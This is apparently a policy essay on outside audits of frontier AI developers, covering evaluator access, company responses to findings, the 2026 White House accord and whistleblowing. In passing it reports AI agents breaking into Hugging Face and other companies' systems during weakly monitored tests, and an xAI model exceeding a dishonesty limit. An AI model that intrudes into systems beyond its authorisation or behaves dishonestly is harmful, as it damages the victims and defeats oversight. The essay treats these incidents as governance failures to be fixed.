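Suppose a developer promises that the AI agents it is testing cannot reach the internet. To check this, an auditor needs access to the test systems and their logs. The auditor also needs a standard that defines a breach, because agents may have to download software from an outside server, and someone must decide whether that counts. The auditor's findings have to reach someone other than the manager whose work they criticize. The developer must then be required to close the gap or explain why it disagrees. If it does neither, it should face a consequence,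 such as a delayed release, the loss of its insurance or a fine.

The first three steps may be enough for a developer that wants to keep its promise and has overlooked a gap. They can also reassure a contingent complier, if it can see the findings about its rivals. A developer that would rather ignore the gap probably won't close it without the last two steps.

### What evaluators have now

Evaluators have made the most progress on access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. METR also works with developers to evaluate some of their models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

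Developers give outside evaluators access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that these evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which speaks for the developers, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the bill and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for evaluators to have "employee-like access".

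Evaluators have no common standard. Each developer's framework sets its own thresholds, so an auditor can usually check a company only against its own promises. METR has published methods that could become a standard. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains how to analyze a developer's internal incidents and judge whether the developer's agents could get away with serious harm. OpenAI published its own advice in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). No developer has to follow either document. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary with the prompt.

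The public often learns little about what evaluators find. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents developers publish with their models, and found that developers had done 68 percent themselves. A few organizations did much of the rest, in some cases with funding from the developers they were helping to evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods.

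Some agreements also contain an exit clause, which lets a developer withhold unfavorable findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. *Embedded Assessments* accepts that such clauses may encourage developers to participate. But developers are most likely to use them when the findings are bad, so the published findings will be more favorable than the findings overall.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a way to protect trade secrets without hiding the result. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would get a structured statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. Readers could then tell a thorough review from a narrow one. The proposal depends on an oversight body that can act on the full report, and the United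 States doesn't yet have one for AI.

### Whether companies respond to findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues, is the largest study of whether companies act on evaluators' findings. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

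The researchers classed 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed it. For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent, they found none.

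Governments did little more with the findings. The researchers documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86 percent figure may overstate the share of serious problems that companies ignored, because a company that fixed a flaw without crediting the outsiders who found it would count as not having responded. Such a company may have had good reason to keep quiet, since describing a repaired weakness in a filter against biological weapons could help someone find another. Other companies may have replaced the model before the report came out, or examined the finding and rejected it on good grounds. The study also covers only published findings, so it leaves out problems that evaluators reported privately and developers fixed before release.

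These possibilities could change the result a great deal. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57 percent instead of 14 percent. A company may also respond publicly by announcing a safeguard that doesn't work.

An outside check fails part of its purpose if the developer doesn't say how it responded to the findings, even if it fixed the problems. A developer that complies only if its rivals do isn't reassured by a repair it never hears about, and customers can't tell a developer that fixes problems from one that ignores the reports. Requiring developers to answer every serious finding within, say, 60 days would remove much of this uncertainty. The answer could be as short as "fixed", "disputed" or "accepted as a risk", and the evaluator could then check it.

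Developers can also ignore warnings from their own staff. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company disregarded them. If that is accurate, the company already had a warning but no obligation to act on it.

Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for response, remediation and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. That is plausible, but comparing institutions can't show how much each mechanism would contribute.

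### What happened when companies stopped choosing their auditors

An auditor can also fail at the third step, by reporting no problems when there are some. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where the most polluting kinds of industrial plants had to send the state regulator an annual report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing a client.

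Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and their colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year experiment on 473 plants, published in 2013. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the experiment made four changes:

- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
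- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. More than half of the plants with a clean report were therefore over the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

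The plants got all four changes together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements without the central fee. The reports also went to a regulator that could close a plant, and the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that honest auditors make a regulator more effective, but not that they can replace one.

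### The accord of September 2026

The White House accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is the most ambitious attempt so far to build outside checks into a voluntary promise by AI developers. According to Mascellino, it covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and commits companies to ensuring that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An independent committee of each company's board must make sure the company fixes any problems its outside auditor reports.

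The committee's role is the best part of the design because it creates a duty to respond, which most evaluations lack. It might also make ignoring an audit legally risky for directors. Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for neglecting safety before the 737 MAX crashes, and in 2021 the directors' insurers agreed to pay $237.5 million. A board that had received an auditor's written warning would find it harder to say that it didn't know, so company lawyers might prefer a narrow audit.

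The accord lets the companies set the standard, and they agreed to meet regularly and work out best practices. It gives neither the public nor the government a right to see an auditor's findings, at least in the terms Mascellino describes.

Trump's description of the accord as "morally binding" is partly true. Chief executives who signed in front of cameras may feel bound by their word, and breaking it would embarrass them. But moral force is weakest when a promise becomes expensive to keep and nobody can see whether the company is keeping it, as may happen with an AI safety control. The phrase also leaves unclear whether a company that hires an auditor and ignores the report has broken its promise or only kept it badly.

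Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, so the companies have little reason to fear a federal law if the accord fails. Trump did say the authorities would "nab" bad actors, naming the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers and so might have been able to use the accord against a signatory that falsely claimed to follow it.

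The administration has since applied some pressure. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that a federal task force adopted its charter on October 15, with 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI's rapid development. It commissioned a report on subjects including "model control and accountability". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

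On December 3 the task force met the six signatories and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
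| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can see in January whether each company has named an auditor. They are less useful for judging the quality of the audit. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies can hire them a month before the minimum standards exist. An auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but it would then be assessing its own advice.

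The companies choose their own auditors. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that says only that they will "hire" one. The statement doesn't specify who pays, but a company normally pays an auditor it hires. This is close to the system that failed in Gujarat. Publicly traded American companies also pay their own financial auditors, but since 2002 the law has required a committee of independent directors to choose and oversee them. The accord's board committees could do the same, but a committee that first meets in late January can't choose an auditor hired in December.

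Personal and professional ties to developers, as well as payment, can threaten an auditor's independence. Curi reports that METR takes no money from frontier developers, yet some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the top companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are fair, because excluding everyone with a connection to a developer would exclude many of the people who know what to look for.

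The signatories could copy much of the Gujarat reform without a new law. They could pay into a common fund, let the task force or another third party assign auditors from an approved list, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organizations can audit a frontier model. The repeat tests would probably help most, since an auditor who expects someone to check the work has a reason to do it properly, even for a friendly client.

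Supporters of the accord see it as a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Trump argued that models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. That is a reason to rely on companies' expertise, but also to doubt that a newly hired auditor will find much. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered.

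Critics think that self-policing can't overcome the pressure to compete. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the risks. Two weeks before the signing, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI made a narrower criticism, telling Curi that the industry's voluntary measures were good but depended on the companies' goodwill, which he did not think was sufficient. The accord adds a way to find out when a company no longer has that goodwill, but only the board can use it.

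*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to outside evaluation as a whole because it lets developers carry on until someone else shows that a model is dangerous, and argues that developers should have to show that the model is safe. It notes that even the British government's AI institute says its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. This is a good argument against treating a passed evaluation as proof of safety. But if nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, shifting the burden of proof would amount to a ban on new ones, and the limits of evaluation are not enough to justify that. The shift would also require a regulator, since an auditor hired by a developer could not impose it.

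### What a FINRA for AI would need

In a July 2026 essay, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). He wrote that frontier models need testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reports that the essay prompted talks about such a body among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September.

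FINRA is a private nonprofit that polices more than 3,000 American brokerages. It is an attractive model for AI oversight because it employs specialists and can update its rules without waiting for Congress. But its authority comes from federal law, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

| Power | What FINRA has | What an AI body would need |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | By law, nearly every brokerage that deals with the public must join | A law requiring frontier developers to join |
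| Rules | It writes them, and the SEC must approve most changes | A public agency to approve its safety standards |
| Access | It can demand documents and testimony | A right to examine unreleased models, logs and staff |
| Sanctions | It can fine, suspend or expel a member | Power to fine a developer or hold back a model |
| Appeals | Members can appeal to the SEC, then to the courts | A similar route for developers |

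Compulsory membership matters most, because the other powers depend on it. A brokerage that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public. If a developer could leave an AI standards body and keep selling its models, the body would hesitate to punish it. Without a law requiring membership, the body would depend on insurers and large customers to make leaving costly, as INPO partly does.

Industry funding need not compromise an overseer, as FINRA shows. Its members pay for it, much as Gujarat's plants paid their auditors, but a brokerage can't switch to a more lenient overseer or withhold its fees after a bad report. An AI body would have fewer members. If six developers shared the cost equally, each would provide a sixth of the budget, which would be another reason to make both membership and fees compulsory.

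The SEC's role protects FINRA's members as well as the public. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body that could block a rival's product would need at least as much supervision, especially if its largest members helped write its rules. The federal government's AI testing center, an independent division of the Commerce Department, could be the supervisor. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about its independence. A developer that had fallen out with the administration might not expect fair treatment from the center.

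Real powers are also of little use outside an overseer's jurisdiction. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment-advice business largely outside their authority. An AI body that tested models only shortly before release could similarly miss problems that occur earlier. It would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. To prevent that kind of incident, it would need authority over how developers test and use models internally, where they have been most reluctant to let outsiders in.

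## Whether accepting a rule has predicted keeping it in AI

Nobody appears to have measured whether frontier developers or their staff think the makers of AI safety rules have a right to be obeyed. The only evidence is indirect, and comes from comparing what companies said about a rule with what they then did. It suggests that a company's endorsement of a rule has been a poor predictor of whether the company would keep it. Employees' beliefs may matter more, though so far they have had a clearer influence on companies' lobbying than on their releases.

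### What researchers have asked AI staff

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the closest thing to a study of legitimacy. It is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven of them were current or former staff of frontier developers. Some questions were about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them.

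Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw practical problems. A threshold precise enough to check might no longer match the danger it was meant to capture, and one researcher at a frontier developer thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". These are mostly doubts about whether a rule would work, and someone can hold them while accepting a government's right to impose it. The worry that enforcement would require authoritarian control is closer to a judgment about legitimacy.

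According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favored measures based on transparency, but in the results only five clearly preferred them to fixed limits. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample may overrepresent people already worried about the subject.

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, has run an anonymous survey of staff at six frontier developers about what stops people from speaking up and which channels they would use. The survey's listed topics don't include whether staff think a rule-maker deserves to be obeyed.

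In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories presumably accept that government has some role, but the statement does not commit them to any rule. It also says that companies are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is how a contingent complier would describe its position.

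### What developers objected to

Companies have objected to who makes a rule and how, to what the rule requires, and to the cost of complying. Only the first kind of objection bears directly on whether companies see the rule as legitimate.

| Developer and rule | Position | Process | Content | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, SB 53 | Endorsed | Would have preferred a federal law | Broadly approved | Little, since it already did most of it |
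| OpenAI, SB 53 | Sought changes in 2025 | Preferred federal or shared standards | Wanted other compliance to count | Duplicate work |
| Meta, EU code | Refused | Code went beyond the AI Act | Legally uncertain | Would hold back AI in Europe |
| xAI, EU code | Signed the safety chapter only | Copyright rules overreached | Accepted the safety rules | Other parts would harm innovation |
| Google, EU code | Signed with reservations | None prominent | Copyright and trade secrets | Could slow AI in Europe |

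Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. The company said the bill would write into law what it and other developers were already doing, so endorsing it required little change. It also argued that without a common duty to disclose, developers could cut back their safety programs to compete. A company can sincerely make this argument for binding its competitors while also hoping to gain from it.

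In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint is the closest any of these companies came to denying a rule-maker's authority, because it implies that officials were using a voluntary code to impose duties that legislators had not approved. But Kaplan also objected to the code's effect on business, so it is hard to tell which objection led Meta to refuse.

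Google shared several of Meta's worries about the code but signed it anyway, so signing is a poor measure of acceptance. A company may sign a code it dislikes because signing is the simplest way to show regulators that it follows the law, or it may refuse to sign one whose safety rules it could easily meet.

A company that says the wrong authority is making a rule may really object to its expense. One test is whether the company supports a similar rule from the authority it prefers. OpenAI and Anthropic partly pass because both supported a comprehensive federal bill in 2026, although supporting a bill commits them to little while Congress is deadlocked. Meta could pass by fully meeting the AI Act's requirements without signing its code of practice, but it is too early to judge whether it will.

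Political donations are better evidence of what a company wants than endorsements, because they cost money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that has opposed candidates who favor state AI laws. Meta set up its own political group in California in August 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation and removed the commitment to pause from its own policy. Anthropic may well want strict rules for everyone, but its support for them did not lead it to keep that commitment.

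Elon Musk's record is stronger evidence for the same point. In August 2024 he publicly supported SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed, while OpenAI and Meta opposed it. A year later, his company xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty.

### Endorsement and enforcement compared

If developers keep safety rules because they accept them, those that endorsed a rule should follow it more closely than those that opposed it, whether or not anyone could enforce it. If enforcement matters more, compliance should depend mainly on whether an authority could enforce the rule.

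| | An authority could enforce the rule | No authority could enforce it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Developer endorsed or wrote it | Anthropic published a framework under SB 53, but a thin one | Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and dropped its pause; xAI broke its honesty limit within a week |
| Developer opposed it or never joined | OpenAI came under SB 53, and critics soon disputed whether it had followed its own framework | DeepSeek signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments and failed the 2026 AI Safety Index |

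Accepting a rule predicts little about whether a developer keeps it, in either column. Among the developers that wrote their own rules and that nobody could hold to them, one kept an expensive set of protections and another committed the clearest breach. Signing a voluntary commitment didn't guarantee better conduct either. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and received the same failing grade as DeepSeek, which hadn't signed. But the index that gave those grades measures overall conduct, not whether developers kept particular promises.

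California could enforce the rule under SB 53, a law that Anthropic had endorsed and OpenAI had opposed. Yet Anthropic promises so little in its document that it would find it hard to break. If SB 53 holds OpenAI to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is at greater risk from the law than Anthropic is.

The comparison doesn't show that enforcement works much better. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and its clearest effect was on what companies published. The developers also differ in wealth, products and size, and there are very few of them. If three of six developers endorsed a rule and three of the six kept it, the same three would do both one time in 20 by chance, and the real record is much messier than that.

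Every developer faced some threat of regulation, since legislators in Washington, Sacramento or Brussels were usually considering laws when companies made their voluntary promises. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that companies came to see some regulation as inevitable and concentrated on shaping it in their favor. A company that endorsed a rule in those circumstances may have been taking a negotiating position.

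Acceptance should matter most where outsiders can't check, but the evidence there is not encouraging. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems while running without the safety monitoring used on their public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that developers often run models internally before doing much safety testing.

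Developers can have a legitimate reason to switch off some safeguards during testing. A model trained to refuse hacking requests would score badly on a hacking test, and its developer would learn little about what it could do. But that doesn't justify weak monitoring, because a developer can watch a model closely without stopping it from trying to hack. Both companies gave their public models protections that their internal tests lacked. They may have underestimated the danger, but if they had firmly accepted their own safety rules, they should have been more careful in these tests.

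### Rules that developers wrote themselves

The Australian nursing homes that improved were those whose directors felt they had influenced an inspection. A developer has far more influence over a framework it writes itself than a director has over an inspection. If influence is what leads people to keep rules, we would expect developers to keep their own frameworks better than any other safety rules.

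AI developers don't clearly keep rules they wrote themselves better than rules that others helped to write. The best-known disputes of 2025 and early 2026 concerned xAI's honesty limit, OpenAI's safeguards and Google's promise to re-evaluate updated models, all of which the companies had written themselves. Developers also have a poor record on some rules that others helped to write, such as the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework. But there is no common scale for comparing a missed deadline with a disputed safeguard. Self-written frameworks may also produce more disputes because some contain specific promises that a watchdog can check.

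Developers can rewrite their own rules, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, so counting breaches makes those rules look better kept than they are.

The EU code is a fairer test of process control, because developers had a say but didn't make the final decision. Thirteen independent experts drew it up with input from more than 1,000 participants, and model developers could comment on successive drafts. Meta refused to sign, while Google signed after having much the same opportunity to comment. That opportunity evidently wasn't enough to persuade Meta, though it may have helped persuade others. Researchers could learn more by comparing the drafts with each developer's comments and checking whether developers who got the changes they requested follow the code more closely.

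### How staff can put pressure on a company

An executive who doesn't feel bound by a safety rule may still depend on researchers who do. According to Curi, competition for staff has pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. One OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best people.

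Even a company that cares only about money can have a reason to keep a safety promise if its researchers believe in it. If breaking the promise caused one leading researcher to leave, and replacing them cost $100 million, the company would lose 100 times SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation. The executives would then have to keep the rule to avoid a penalty, and that penalty would exist because the researcher accepts the rule.

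The clearest results so far concern lobbying. Curi reports that Brockman scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticized. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Employees say they helped bring about this change, while OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology. Both could be right. The July break-in and the political backlash that followed also gave executives their own reasons to change course.

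Staff seem to have had less success holding companies to particular safety rules. Anthropic employees assured Oliver Habryka that the company's policy was binding, and they may have believed it, but the company's leaders still removed the commitment to pause.

Public resignations have had mixed results:

- **April 2025.** Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief opposing the company's plan to remove its nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May, citing talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The former employees may have helped, but the attorneys general had legal power over the change.
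- **February 2026.** Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week. Neither company announced a stricter rule in response, and Anthropic loosened its policy later that month.
- **September 2026.** Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention and calls from AI chief executives for a slowdown over the following days.
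- **October 2026.** David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports. No specific change at OpenAI has been linked to his departure.

Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon's case was unusual because colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, said Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Criticism is harder for a company to discount when it comes from the head of its safety research than from a former employee, who can be called disgruntled.

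Two months later, Anthropic delayed its next model, which is consistent with staff pressure having worked. But Coxon was protesting about the danger of the technology, not a breach of Anthropic's policy. Such pressure can make a company more cautious without making it more likely to follow its written rules, and it depends on staff continuing to care more about safety than about the value of their shares.

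*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that by late November many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that those who spoke to Mills feared executives would put profit first. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The sources were anonymous and may not represent most staff. Still, if the people closest to the models don't expect their leaders to give up profit for safety, outsiders have little reason to assume that they will.

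### What happens to staff who report a problem

Staff can reveal breaches that auditors and officials miss, but only if they feel safe doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026. OpenAI said that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

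OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to decide who is right. A company needs to protect secrets, and someone who works on safety can mishandle them. But the researchers warned that the firings had made colleagues more reluctant to disagree openly, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. That reluctance would also make METR's work harder, since an outside evaluator depends on employees to explain what they know.

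*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses several reasons employees stay silent. They may fear retaliation, expect nothing to change, or work in a group whose members quietly agree not to report each other. Some don't know how to report a concern. *Call on AI Companies*, part of a campaign launched in mid-2025, found from interviews that many current and former staff did not know, understand or trust their company's internal system. Of the six companies it examined, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, and it did so after public criticism of agreements that stopped departing staff from disparaging it.

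By the end of the year the campaign was not alone, but it had little visible success. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which collected companies' own answers that November, lists Anthropic's policy as still private, though the company expected to share more soon. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that another company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal channels.

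A good written whistleblowing policy may not help much either. xAI's framework promises that employees can anonymously report noncompliance without retaliation, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 75 percent for encouraging staff to speak up, though they noted that it gave little detail. Such reports can expose hidden breaches, but xAI published the evidence of its best-known breach in its own model card and released the model anyway, so a whistleblower would have had nothing to add.

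AIWI reviewed AI and technology cases and found that most whistleblowers raised their concerns internally first, and usually went outside only after that failed. What they can achieve by going outside depends partly on whether an outside authority can act, as the attorneys general could in OpenAI's restructuring.

SB 53 also affects which whistleblowers are protected. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of a law or regulation to a government agency or inside the company. Before 2026, breaking a safety framework was not in itself a violation of California law, so an engineer who reported a skipped test might have had no protection. SB 53 made this a violation for large developers, so the general law should now protect that engineer, even if assessing catastrophic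 risk is not part of the job.
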